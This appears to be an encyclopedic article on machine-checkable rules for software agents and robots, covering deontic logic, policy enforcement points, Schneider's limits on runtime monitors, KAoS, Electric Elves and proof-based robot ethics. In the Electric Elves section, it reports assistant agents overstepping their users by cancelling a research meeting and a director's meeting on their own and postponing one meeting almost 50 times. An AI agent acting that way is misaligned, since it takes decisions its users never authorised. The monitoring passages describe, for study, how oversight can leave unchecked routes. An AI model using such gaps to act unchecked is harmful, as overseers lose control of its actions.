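# Machine-checkable permissions and obligations for software agents and robots

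## Permissions, obligations and the point where they are enforced

Machine-checkable permissions and obligations are rules about the conduct of a software agent or a robot, written so that a program can check whether they are followed. A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as sending a message, moving money or installing other software. The rules sit outside the agent's own program, and a separate component checks the agent's proposed actions against them before the actions take effect. People who build these systems call such a rule a policy.

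Machine-checkable permissions and obligations draw on two older fields, deontic logic and computer security. Deontic logic is the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. It has roots in medieval Islamic and European thought, and Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951 made it a full branch of symbolic logic. Computer security contributed the practice of checking each request for a file or device against a list of rights. Engineers have since combined the two in varied systems, including KAoS, a set of policy services for software agents; the "ethical governor" for armed robots; and Rei, a policy language that its developers now apply to agents built on large language models.

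### Four kinds of rule

Consider a robot that carries medicines around a hospital. The hospital gives it four rules for one ward:

- It may enter the ward to make a delivery.
- It must report each entry to the nurses' station within one minute.
- It must not enter between ten at night and six in the morning.
- It need not report an entry when a nurse walks in with it.

The entry rule is a permission and the night rule is a prohibition. The reporting rule is an obligation because it requires an action, in this case after a certain event and by a deadline. The last rule is a dispensation, which releases the robot from an obligation it would otherwise have. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four terms for language-model agents. In its banking example, a payments agent must report large transactions to the US authorities,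 and a dispensation lifts that duty when the other party belongs to a legally exempt class.

Deontic logic ties these notions together. The usual approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) follows, starts from obligation alone and defines the rest. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", and ¬ for "not". Then:

- F p (p is forbidden) means O ¬p: it is obligatory that not p.
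- P p (p is permitted) means ¬O ¬p: it is not obligatory that not p, so p is not forbidden.

If r stands for "the robot reports", a dispensation is ¬O r, which by definition is equivalent to P ¬r, a permission not to report. Standard Deontic Logic, the most studied system, adds the principle that obligations never conflict, ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p), so everything the robot might do is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. The system deliberately omits the principle "if O p, then p" because robots and people sometimes break rules, which is also why enforcement mechanisms are needed.

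### When two rules collide

At eleven at night the robot arrives with a routine delivery. Let e stand for "the robot enters". The entry rule gives P e, which is ¬O ¬e, and the night rule contradicts it by giving O ¬e. If a standing order also requires blood to reach the ward whenever a doctor asks for it, then on a night when a doctor asks, the robot has both O e and O ¬e.

Standard Deontic Logic does not allow O e and O ¬e to hold together. Dropping its no-conflict principle does not solve the problem, because the remaining axioms still combine the two into O (e ∧ ¬e). A contradiction implies every statement, and in this logic whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so the robot would have a duty to do everything, including unlock the drug cabinet. Logicians call this deontic explosion. Some avoid it with weaker logics that block one of the steps. Others rank the duties,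 just as a parent's duty to rush a choking child to hospital overrides a lunch appointment.

Designers of policy systems mostly resolve conflicts between rules by ranking them. The standards body OASIS, in its 2024 draft of version 4.0 of the access-control language XACML, offers several ways of combining rules. Under "deny-overrides", a single denial overrides any permission, so the robot stays out at night even if it has blood to deliver. Under "permit-overrides", a single permission overrides any denial, which would make the night rule pointless, since the entry rule applies at all hours. Under "first-applicable", the first rule in the list that fits the request wins, so the hospital could put the blood order above the night rule and the night rule above the entry rule. The list would then show the order of the rules but not the reason for it. Joshi and colleagues object to this and prefer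 an explicit statement that one named rule outranks another, which a higher authority can in turn govern. A dispensation must also be given precedence, because "need not report" otherwise contradicts "must report".

Standard Deontic Logic also derives "it is obligatory that the letter is mailed or burned" from "it is obligatory that the letter is mailed", a puzzle known as Ross's paradox. On the ward, a robot's duty to report an entry would likewise imply a duty to report it or erase the log, which the robot could fulfil by erasing the log. In *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) take such paradoxes as evidence that obligation, permission and prohibition are much harder to handle than they look. They built a workbench on which a designer can swap the underlying logic and test the consequences. A simpler engine that only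 looks up the rules for a named action never draws Ross's inference, but it also misses useful ones.

### Deciding and enforcing

In the OASIS model, a policy decision point evaluates the rules that apply to a request and returns a decision. A policy enforcement point makes the request and carries out the decision. The enforcement point sits between the agent's choice of an action and its execution, and is the last place where the action can be stopped. In a robot, the component in this position is often called a governor, and it may allow, change or veto the actions the robot proposes.

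At two in the afternoon, the robot's planner proposes to enter the ward. The enforcement point holds the motors and sends the decision point a request giving the robot's identity, the action, the ward and the time. The decision point finds that the entry rule applies and the night rule does not, and returns "permit" together with the duty to report. The enforcement point then releases the motors. If the planner proposes the same action at eleven at night, the decision point returns "deny" and the robot stays in the corridor.

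One reason for the split is upkeep. OASIS points out that changing a policy becomes expensive and unreliable when a large organisation configures every enforcement point separately. With a common set of rules, the hospital can change its visiting hours without touching the robot's program. Another reason is that the check does not depend on how the agent reasons. In the architecture that Benzmüller and colleagues describe, an explicit "ethical reasoner" assesses the actions a planner suggests before they are executed, whether the planner is a neural network or a set of hand-written rules.

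Suppose the robot asks to enter the linen store, and the hospital has no rule about it. The logic doesn't settle the question, since neither F p nor P p follows from the absence of a rule. Default deny settles it by treating whatever the rules do not explicitly permit as forbidden. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists this among its design principles for secure computers as "fail-safe defaults".

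An error, like the absence of an applicable rule, can leave the decision point without a "permit" or "deny" answer. If the robot's clock fails, the decision point cannot evaluate the night rule and returns "indeterminate". OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013) defines two kinds of enforcement point for such cases. A deny-biased one refuses access unless the answer is "permit", while a permit-biased one allows access unless the answer is "deny". The deny-biased kind fits with default deny, but refusal can be dangerous for a physical machine, since a robot that halts in front of a fire door is also a hazard.

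All of this assumes that every route to the action runs through the enforcement point. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider wrote that the monitor must receive a correct and complete record of what the system does, and that the system must be unable to tamper with the monitor. He warned that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some deep in the code, and that a rule against sending must cover them all. Similarly, if a ward's service lift is not connected to the enforcement point, a robot could use it to enter unchecked.

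### One action or a whole history

The night rule needs only the current request and a clock, but other rules depend on what the agent did earlier. Schneider's example is a program that may read files and send messages, but may not send a message after reading a file, because the message could leak the file's contents. The monitor enforces this rule by keeping track of two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor to the second state, which has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it then tries to send a message. A hospital might let a robot enter both the isolation ward and the newborn ward, but not the newborn ward after the isolation ward unless someone has disinfected the robot. A check based only on the current request would allow both entries.

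Schneider also worked out how far such monitors can go. He considered mechanisms that watch a system's steps one by one and terminate it when it is about to break the policy. Let A(σ) mean that a run σ is acceptable. A monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

- The policy judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If a finite run τ is unacceptable, every continuation of it is too: ¬A(τ) implies ¬A(τσ) for all σ.
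- Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after some finite number of steps: ¬A(σ) implies that ¬A holds of some finite opening stretch of σ.

Computer scientists call policies of this sort safety properties, and summarise them as "nothing bad ever happens". Limits on the flow of information fail the first condition, because whether an observer can infer a secret from a program's output depends on what the output would have been had the secret been different, and no single run shows that. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending, which blocks some harmless messages along with the leaks.

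### Why a veto cannot fulfil an obligation

A robot that never moves satisfies the night rule. Schneider shows more generally that preventing further behaviour never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that stopped everything would comply with every safety property. A veto can therefore always enforce a prohibition, though it makes the system less useful. Obligations are different because standing still can violate them.

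In Schneider's example of a shop, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service once a customer has paid, but it cannot ensure delivery, because the seller may do nothing. No finite sequence of events proves that the service will never be delivered, so the monitor never has a point at which to intervene. Similarly, the hospital could block every function of the robot except its radio after an entry, and the robot could still send nothing.

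A deadline makes the violation of an obligation a definite event at a definite time, but Schneider noticed that this is not enough for enforcement, because no monitor can stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, developed this remark into a theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a policy that forbids a login for at least three time units after a failure, because it can count clock ticks after the failure and block logins in the meantime. It cannot enforce a policy that requires a delivery within three time units of a request. After three ticks without a delivery, the policy has not yet been violated, so the monitor must allow the run. The fourth tick violates the policy, and the monitor cannot block a tick. The general condition for enforceability is that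 every violation must result from an action the monitor can block.

A rule's grammar is therefore a poor guide to whether a veto can enforce it. By the definitions above, "must report" and "must not fail to report" are the same rule. A veto can enforce a rule that an agent breaks by acting, because the act can be intercepted, but not one that the agent breaks by failing to act.

Designers have a few partial ways around the limit. They can convert the duty into a gate, so that the robot may not enter the ward again until it has reported its last entry. This is a prohibition that depends on past events, which a monitor can enforce, but a robot that never returns need never report. They can also give the duty to the enforcement point. In XACML, the enforcement point is responsible for the obligations attached to a decision. A permit-biased one, for instance, may act on a "deny" that carries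 obligations only if it understands them and can and will discharge them. This suits a log entry, which the door controller can write without the robot's help, much better than a delivery of blood. Finally, they can record the duty and check whether the robot fulfils it, much as people do with most legal duties. Joshi and colleagues say their system is certain to issue an obligation but only tracks whether the agent fulfils it, using a deadline, an alarm to a responsible person and a later audit.

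### Adjustable autonomy

A policy can permit some actions freely, forbid others, and allow the rest only if a human approves. Adjustable autonomy means changing which actions need approval while the system is running. The hospital might replace its night rule with one that forbids night entry unless the charge nurse agrees. The decision point treats the nurse's approval as another fact in the request, like the time. During an outbreak the hospital could waive approval until midnight, and after a collision it could require approval for every entry, day or night. The hospital can make all of these changes without altering the robot's program.

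Someone must also control who can move the boundary. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial firms, where staff gradually relax confirmation requirements and raise thresholds until a system has the powers of a high-risk deployment but still runs under the rules of a cautious pilot. They propose writing the threshold into the policy, so that raising it requires authorisation and is recorded. The record shows who approved each change, but this doesn't ensure that the approver thought about it.

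### Rules of engagement and the laws of war

An armed robot's rules come largely from military orders and law. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, quotes the US definition of rules of engagement as directives from a military authority that set out when, and within what limits, American forces start or continue combat with forces they encounter. Commanders issue these rules before an engagement, with advice from military lawyers. The rules must comply fully with the laws of war, so they can narrow what the law allows but not widen it. In one of the paper's examples, a drone may attack enemy convoys only inside zones that its commanders marked out for the mission.

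International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and from fighters who have surrendered or are wounded, and to attack only the combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Arkin and colleagues define it more loosely as avoiding excessive force in reaching an objective, which leaves out the weighing of civilian harm. Precaution, as set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, call off an attack that proves unlawful, and give warning where circumstances permit. Arkin and colleagues hold that deontic logic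 can express the prohibitions, permissions and obligations in this body of law. Distinction and proportionality largely prohibit attacks, so a veto suits them, provided the machine correctly identifies who is in front of it. Precaution consists mostly of duties to do something, which a veto can enforce only by withholding fire until someone or something has verified the target.

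## KAoS: policy services for software agents

KAoS is a set of services for writing policies about software agents, checking those policies against one another, and enforcing them while the agents run. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues began work on it in the mid-1990s. By 2003 the team was at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, with funding from NASA and from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, is the fullest technical account from that period. The team wanted to limit what agents can do when they run without constant supervision and may be buggy or malicious. Nobody can rely on such an agent to check itself, so KAoS keeps both the rules and the check outside the agent's program.

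### Domains, actions and policies

KAoS groups people and agents into domains. A domain can be a whole organisation, an office or a team whose membership changes by the hour. Domains can be nested, one domain can span several computers, and an agent may belong to more than one if policy allows it. A component called a Domain Manager decides whether an agent may join. Because policies can refer to a domain, a rule about "members of headquarters" also covers agents that join later.

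KAoS has the same four kinds of rule as the hospital ward, under other names. A permission is a positive authorization, a prohibition is a negative authorization, and a dispensation is a negative obligation.

Policy authors write all four kinds of policy using a shared ontology, a formal vocabulary that programs can reason over. In 2003 the basic ontology had 79 classes and 41 properties, covering actions, actors, groups, places and the policies themselves, and each application could add its own. The team wrote it in DAML, a language for describing web content that preceded the current standard, OWL. A KAoS policy applies to a class of actions, which its author defines by restricting properties such as who performs the action and where a message goes. The ontology defines an unencrypted message as a kind of message, so a rule about messages covers unencrypted ones without naming them.

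### One policy from authoring to enforcement

Uszok and colleagues use the example of a domain called Arabello-HQ, whose members must not communicate with outsiders without encryption. An administrator writes this rule in the graphical KAoS Policy Administration Tool. The tool queries a theorem prover for the actions that the chosen agents can perform, then for the properties of the chosen action, then for the values each property can take. The menus therefore narrow with every choice. They list only actions for which enforcement code exists, so the administrator cannot issue a rule that nothing could enforce.

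The tool then generates a definition of the forbidden class of actions. In the notation of description logic, the family of logics behind DAML, it reads:

P1Action ⊑ UnencryptedCommunication ⊓ ∀performedBy.Member ⊓ ∀hasDestination.NonMember

The actions in P1Action are unencrypted communications from members to destinations outside the domain. The policy is a negative authorization that controls P1Action. It has a priority of 1, records the time of its last update, and specifies enforcement on the sender's side, which is sensible when headquarters has no control over the outsiders' machines.

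Once the administrator commits the policy, the Domain Manager checks it for conflicts and passes it to the Guards. Each Guard is responsible for one computing environment, such as a Java virtual machine. The Guard needs an enforcer, which is code that intercepts one kind of action on one kind of platform. If the Guard has no enforcer for unencrypted communication, it fetches one from a registry, even while agents are running.

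When a headquarters agent tries to send a plain-text message to a supplier, the enforcer intercepts the message and builds a description of the attempt, with the agent's identity, the class of action and the destination. It compares each property with the range in the policy, finds that all match, and blocks the message. If the agent writes to a colleague instead, the destination does not match, so the prohibition does not apply.

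When no policy applies, KAoS lets each domain choose whether to permit or forbid by default, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder would have every domain deny. An agent that belongs to two domains with different defaults gets the default of the higher-priority domain. KAoS is more cautious when information is missing. If the enforcer cannot tell where a message is going, it assumes that any prohibition covers the destination and no permission does. Uszok and colleagues left open whether this assumption would suit all applications.

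Enforcers keep their own copies of the policies, which makes checks faster and lets enforcement continue if the connection to the central directory fails. The developers say the worst outcome of such a failure is that enforcers temporarily can't receive policy changes. This can be serious, because a missed change may be one that withdraws a permission from an agent that has started to misbehave.

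KAoS meets Schneider's condition that a monitor must cover every route to an action to different degrees on different platforms. Controls built into the operating system or virtual machine cover any program that runs there, however it was written. On the CoABS Grid, a DARPA system for connecting agents, developers had to change one class reference in their code to bring their agents under KAoS policies. Agents without the change stayed outside the domains and typically received very limited permissions from agents inside them. Either way, the programmer who writes an enforcer must match the intercepted event to the right class in the ontology, or a correct policy would apply to the wrong actions.

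### Finding conflicts before an agent acts

XACML's combining rules settle disagreements when a request arrives. KAoS looks for them when someone adds or changes a policy, or when an agent's status changes, for instance because it joins a domain. It handles three types of conflict:

- an action is both permitted and forbidden;
- an action is both required and not required;
- an action is required but forbidden.

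The hospital robot ran into the last of these when a doctor ordered blood at night. To find conflicts, the program sorts all policies by precedence and compares each one with those below it. Two policies conflict if their types clash and the theorem prover cannot show that no action could belong to both of their action classes. This works even when the policies differ in level of detail, with one covering "communication" and the other a particular kind of message.

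When policies conflict, KAoS gives precedence to the one with the higher priority number, or to the more recently updated one if the numbers are equal. If the author gives no number, the policy may inherit one from its author or from the class of action. A human may decide between two policies of equal precedence. These rules are simple to apply, but they do not record why one policy should outrank another, an objection Joshi and colleagues raise against ordered lists. For example, a hasty new permission overrides a careful older prohibition with the same number. Uszok and colleagues planned to let administrators rank policies in other ways, including by the authority of whoever issued them.

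KAoS does not simply discard the losing policy. It cuts out the part that overlaps with the winner and keeps the rest, a step the developers call harmonization. Suppose a later policy, with priority 2, permits the headquarters press agents to send any message to newspapers. The older prohibition has lower precedence, and the overlap is unencrypted messages from press agents to newspapers. KAoS replaces the prohibition with two narrower ones:

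- Members other than press agents must not send unencrypted messages to any outsider.
- Press agents must not send unencrypted messages to outsiders other than newspapers.

The general method treats a policy as a product of sets, one for the actors, one for the actions and one for each further property. Let the losing policy be L = L₁ × … × Lₙ and the winning one H = H₁ × … × Hₙ. What remains of L is the union of n pieces, of which the k-th is

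Sₖ = (L₁ ∩ H₁) × … × (Lₖ₋₁ ∩ Hₖ₋₁) × (Lₖ \ Hₖ) × Lₖ₊₁ × … × Lₙ.

Each piece matches H on the properties before k and differs from it on property k, so no piece overlaps with H or with another piece. In the press example, n is 3. The piece for the action is empty because the press agents' permission covers all messages, encrypted or not.

The new policies inherit the old one's precedence and date, and KAoS keeps a pointer to the original so that it can restore that policy if someone deletes the one that overrode it. The administration tool shows the administrator the resulting policies, which matters because each further exception can split them again, and the rules in force may end up quite unlike the ones people wrote.

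### Obligations and adjustable autonomy

In 2003 KAoS could represent obligations and resolve conflicts between them, but it could enforce only authorizations. Uszok and colleagues gave the same reason as Schneider, that blocking actions cannot make an agent perform a required one. In their example, an agent must report its status every five minutes. An enforcer can watch for the report and, if none comes, try to diagnose and fix the problem, reduce the agent's permissions, or publish the lapse to a reputation service. The team also planned "enablers", components that would help an agent carry out selected obligations.

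Administrators can change policies while agents are running, so they can use the four types of policy to adjust an agent's autonomy. A new prohibition reduces the set of actions an agent may choose, and a new permission expands it, at least in a domain that forbids actions by default. An obligation requires an agent to do something it could otherwise leave undone, and a waiver removes that requirement. None of these changes affects what the agent is able to do. For example, an agent with no translation code still can't translate a document after it gets permission. However, KAoS can also reduce ability. On Aroma, a virtual machine that the team used, Guards could limit the amount and rate of an agent's processor, disk and network use.

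Rules in the policy language can also allow or require infrastructure agents and authorized people to approve or enforce policies. An organisation could therefore specify who may widen an agent's permissions, which would partly address the authority creep that Joshi and colleagues describe in banks.

The team was investigating policy-based adjustable autonomy for the Personal Satellite Assistant, a softball-sized flying robot that NASA was designing to work inside spacecraft. Bradshaw's group later shifted its emphasis. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, lists adjustable autonomy as one of many approaches to teamwork between people and machines, and treats the partners' interdependence as central to design.

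### What the trials measured

The developers applied KAoS in several research programmes. In the Coalition Operations Experiment, which modelled a multinational military operation, KAoS represented the coalition's structure as domains and policies, while a companion system called Nomads confined untrusted agents. Ultra*Log, a DARPA logistics project, used KAoS in work on keeping supply software running under cyberattack.

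Uszok and colleagues report measuring only the speed of the policy service. On a 1.2 GHz Pentium III, committing a policy, resolving conflicts and harmonizing took a fraction of a second. Adding each new policy to the theorem prover's database took about ten times as long, for reasons the team did not yet fully understand. They called these tests limited. Because they did not measure how often enforcers blocked harmful actions or harmless ones, or whether administrators managed to express the rules they intended, the evidence supports KAoS more as a design than as a safeguard.

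The developers also acknowledged that the language did not adequately support reasoning about actions made up of smaller actions, handled conditional policies in an ad hoc way, and treated time incompletely. This last limitation partly affects even the hospital's simple night rule.

### Computing when to hand over a decision

In KAoS, a person decides in advance which actions an agent may take and changes the rules as circumstances change. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), the agent itself decides when to involve a human. The test bed was Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California that gave each member of a research group a software assistant called Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, found presenters for seminars and ordered lunch. Its hardest regular task was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on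 time. Friday could ask the user, who usually knew better, but colleagues might be kept waiting if the user didn't answer.

An earlier version of Friday learned decision trees from users' past choices, including a rule for when to ask the user. At first, it waited indefinitely for an answer. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. Performance improved, but the assistants made some dramatic mistakes once they ran around the clock. One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples, and a third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

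Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence of handovers and delays, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. H stands for giving the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for changing the arrangements with the team, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide", and HDA means "ask, postpone if there is no answer, and finally decide".

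The agent compares strategies by expected utility. Let P(t) be the probability density of the user answering at time t, Q_H and Q_A the expected quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) the cost to the team of having waited until t. If the agent takes the decision back at time T, the strategy HA is worth

EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_A(T) − W(T)] · ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt.

The first integral covers cases where the user answers in time, and the rest covers cases where the agent has to decide. A delay postpones the point at which waiting carries a high penalty, but the delay also carries a penalty.

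No strategy is best in every situation, but this model gives conditions for each kind of step. The agent should eventually take the decision back if, at some moment, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and its own. If waiting costs do not accelerate and the user is equally likely to answer at any moment, the agent should leave the decision with the user indefinitely. Delays help most when the user is moderately likely to answer, since a user who is very likely to reply needs no extra time and one who is very unlikely to reply will not use it.

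Scerri and colleagues then put in estimates for their own office. They assumed that users answered a dialog box on a workstation in five minutes on average and a message on a handheld device in an hour, and that waiting costs rose exponentially. The model gave these expected utilities:

| Meeting | User's location | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user active | Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
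| Small, user active | Away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small, user active | Meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large, user passive | Office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user passive | Away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large, user passive | Meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Asking and then taking the decision back is the best strategy, or within a fraction of the best, in every row. Asking and waiting without limit, as the first version of Friday did, is disastrous. When the user is away and the meeting is large, asking is no better than deciding at once. The enormous negative numbers come from the assumed exponential penalties, so the ranking of the strategies is more informative than the size of the numbers.

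In practice Friday used a Markov decision process, a model that lists possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what follows. A standard algorithm uses the model to compute the best action for every situation. The model for one meeting had 2,800 situations. Ten users ran the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own.

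According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the earlier catastrophic errors recurred, and most of the remaining mistakes were questions asked a few minutes too early. This is evidence from real use, which KAoS lacked, but the researchers were among the users, and they ran no controlled comparison with the old version over the same meetings. Some people adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy with their location posted on the web.

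Users still wanted guarantees beyond the agent's calculations, so the team let them forbid or require particular situations or actions. Some users prohibited moving meetings to lunchtime, and some prohibited Friday from acting without asking in certain circumstances. Formally, a forbidden situation must have probability 0 under the agent's plan, and a required one must have probability 1. The designers also imposed a hard rule by assigning an infinite penalty to a fourth postponement.

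Unlike a KAoS prohibition, these rules are part of the agent's planning. If they forbid every action in some situation, that situation becomes forbidden too, and so does any earlier action that might lead to it. A KAoS enforcer stops a forbidden step only when the agent attempts it, when the agent may have no good move left. The agent can also plan for an obligation by choosing a course that is certain, according to the model, to fulfil it. But the guarantee holds only if the model's probabilities are right and the agent follows its plan, and KAoS was built for agents that might not follow theirs. The two approaches could be combined, with the agent calculating when to ask and an outside enforcer holding it to the limits.

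Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) later extended the calculation in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*. They put the strategies into small mobile programs that travel around a team to find a human who can decide, or make the decision themselves, and reported initial results with many drones and few people. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2009) objected that existing methods are slow and hand over control inaccurately because they divide time into steps, and that they ignore inconsistencies in decisions made by humans and agents together. Both objections apply to Electric Elves, which modelled time in fine steps and assumed that any answer the user gave was correct.

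## Robots that act only on a proof of permissibility

In a domain that permits actions by default, a KAoS enforcer blocks only those that match a prohibition. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes a stricter test for robots that could harm people in hospitals or on battlefields. A robot may perform an action only if it can prove, in a deontic logic chosen by humans, that the action is ethically permissible. It must also perform every relevant action that the logic makes obligatory, except where obligations conflict.

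Their main reason for requiring a proof is trust. Tests show only that a robot behaved well in the cases its builders tried, while a proof covers every case in which its premises are true. They also expect that overseers could read the proofs in ordinary English.

### From an ethical code to a proof

The method has five steps:

1. Humans choose an ethical code. It could be a general theory, such as utilitarianism, together with specific rules that classify medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory.
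2. Logicians translate the code into formulas of a chosen logic.
3. They add axioms with no ethical content. Some are general, such as the order of moments in time, and some describe the robot's surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan.
4. Programmers implement the logic's rules of inference, so that a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, can work with the combined axioms.
5. Overseers receive an interactive version of the system for questions the robot cannot settle alone.

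Γ is the set of all the axioms. Γ ⊢ P means that P is provable from them, and Γ ⊬ P means that it is not.

Standard Deontic Logic applies "ought" to states of affairs and has no place for the agent who must act. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic that John Horty devised and Murakami axiomatised, with two operators for an agent α:

- Δ_α P means "α sees to it that P".
- ⊙_α P means "α ought to see to it that P".

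The second operator assigns a duty to α. It does not mean "it ought to be the case that α sees to it that P", which is a judgement about how the world should be.

### Two robots, two patients and four codes

In the paper's example, robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is regaining her strength. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could end the life support without authorisation, so that five other people can receive organs. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. Call these actions *term* and *delay*. Bringsjord and colleagues ranked the outcomes with signs instead of numbers, so as not to suggest a utilitarian calculation:

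| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps life support on | Gives the drug on time | +!! (best) |
| Keeps life support on | Delays the drug | − |
| Ends life support | Gives the drug on time | −! |
| Ends life support | Delays the drug | −!! (worst) |

They then asked whether the best outcome is provable under each of four ethical codes. In this table, O names a code, not the operator for obligation.

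| Code | Duties | Is +!! provable? |
|---|---|---|
| J | ⊙_R1 term | No |
| J* | ⊙_R1 term and ⊙_R2 delay | No |
| O | ⊙_R2 ¬delay | No |
| O* | ⊙_R2 ¬delay and ⊙_R1 ¬term | Yes |

The proof for O* assumes that the duties are stringent and that robots always fulfil stringent duties. The paper writes the second assumption as ⊙_α(⊙_α P) → Δ_α P. The two duties in O* then yield Δ_R1 ¬term and Δ_R2 ¬delay, and the ranking of outcomes gives +!!. J and J* fail because they require R1 to kill its patient. O fails because it secures the pain relief but has no rule about life support.

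The example tests whole codes before anyone deploys the robots, not single actions as the robots propose them. Its result also follows almost directly from its premises, since O* consists of exactly the two duties that produce the outcome ranked best. The example shows that the method works, but not that it can settle a hard case.

### The doctrine of double effect

A code like O* gives little help when every option harms someone. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalised a principle for such cases. The doctrine of double effect sometimes allows an action that does harm, if the harm is a side effect of doing good. Ethicists have long used it to justify self-defence, and a related principle, double intention, appears in the ethical governor for armed robots. In their version an action complies with the doctrine if:

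- C1: the action is not forbidden in itself;
- C2: its net good exceeds some positive threshold γ;
- C3: the agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- C4: the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
- C5: if there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have to act, so the action is unavoidable.

To express these clauses they used the deontic cognitive event calculus. It extends the event calculus, an older logic in which actions start and end "fluents", conditions that hold at some times and not at others, such as a person being dead. The extended calculus adds operators for an agent's mental states and duties. For an agent a at time t, K(a, t, φ) means that a knows φ, B(a, t, φ) that a believes it, and I(a, t, φ) that a intends it. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that a ought to bring about χ if φ holds. Under one rule, if a has such a duty, believes that it has it,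 and believes φ, then a intends χ.

An ordinary theorem prover cannot handle these operators safely. Suppose a detective knows that the knife's owner is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. If Moe owns the knife, an ordinary prover may substitute "Moe" for "the knife's owner" and conclude that the detective does know Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction. The team's program, ShadowProver, prevents such substitutions by replacing each formula about a mental state or duty with an opaque symbol before it calls an ordinary prover. It alternates these calls with applying special rules for knowledge, intention and duty.

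### The clauses as formulas

Let μ(f, y) be the value of fluent f at time y, α_I the fluents that an action α starts, α_T those it ends, and H the latest time considered. The formal clauses, slightly simplified, are:

- F1: α is not forbidden, that is, the agent has no duty to refrain from it in the situation σ.
- F2: Γ ⊢ Σ_{y=t+1}^{H} ( Σ_{f∈α_I} μ(f, y) − Σ_{f∈α_T} μ(f, y) ) > γ.
- F3a: Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for at least one good effect f.
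- F3b: Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for every bad effect f.
- F4: Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(f_b, t₁), Holds(f_g, t₂)) for every bad effect f_b and good effect f_g.

The symbol ▷ means "is a means to". To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every axiom that mentions the things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then disappears, the bad effect was a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of a stone that breaks a window. Without the stone, the window stays whole. They admit that the definition becomes less intuitive when the two events share an object.

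C5 has no formal counterpart because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to compute. The omission matters because F1 to F4 don't compare an action with its alternatives. If a robot could save two people either by braking or by steering into a third person, steering would still satisfy F1 to F4.

### Two runaway trolleys

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the formulas on two problems from a set of 19 that psychologists had put to human subjects. In both, a trolley is about to kill two people on a track. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it would kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push a third person in front of the trolley, which would stop the trolley but kill him. Each death has a value of −1 and γ is 0.5. The axioms include a duty to save the two people, and the calculus derives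 the agent's intention from that duty.

Switching the trolley passes every test, while pushing the man fails F4 alone. If the program deletes the third person from the first problem, the switch still saves the two. If it deletes him from the second, nothing stops the trolley. The program took the following times, in seconds:

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Number of axioms | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating no action | 0.591 | 0.602 |
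| Simulating the action | 1.116 | 0.801 |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 (holds) | 0.055 (fails) |

F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both problems together.

The verdicts agree with the doctrine as philosophers usually apply it, but two cases are a small test. The second case also shows an oddity in the definition of means. The man's body stops the trolley and would do so even if he survived, but the program counts his death as a means because deleting him removes both his body and his death.

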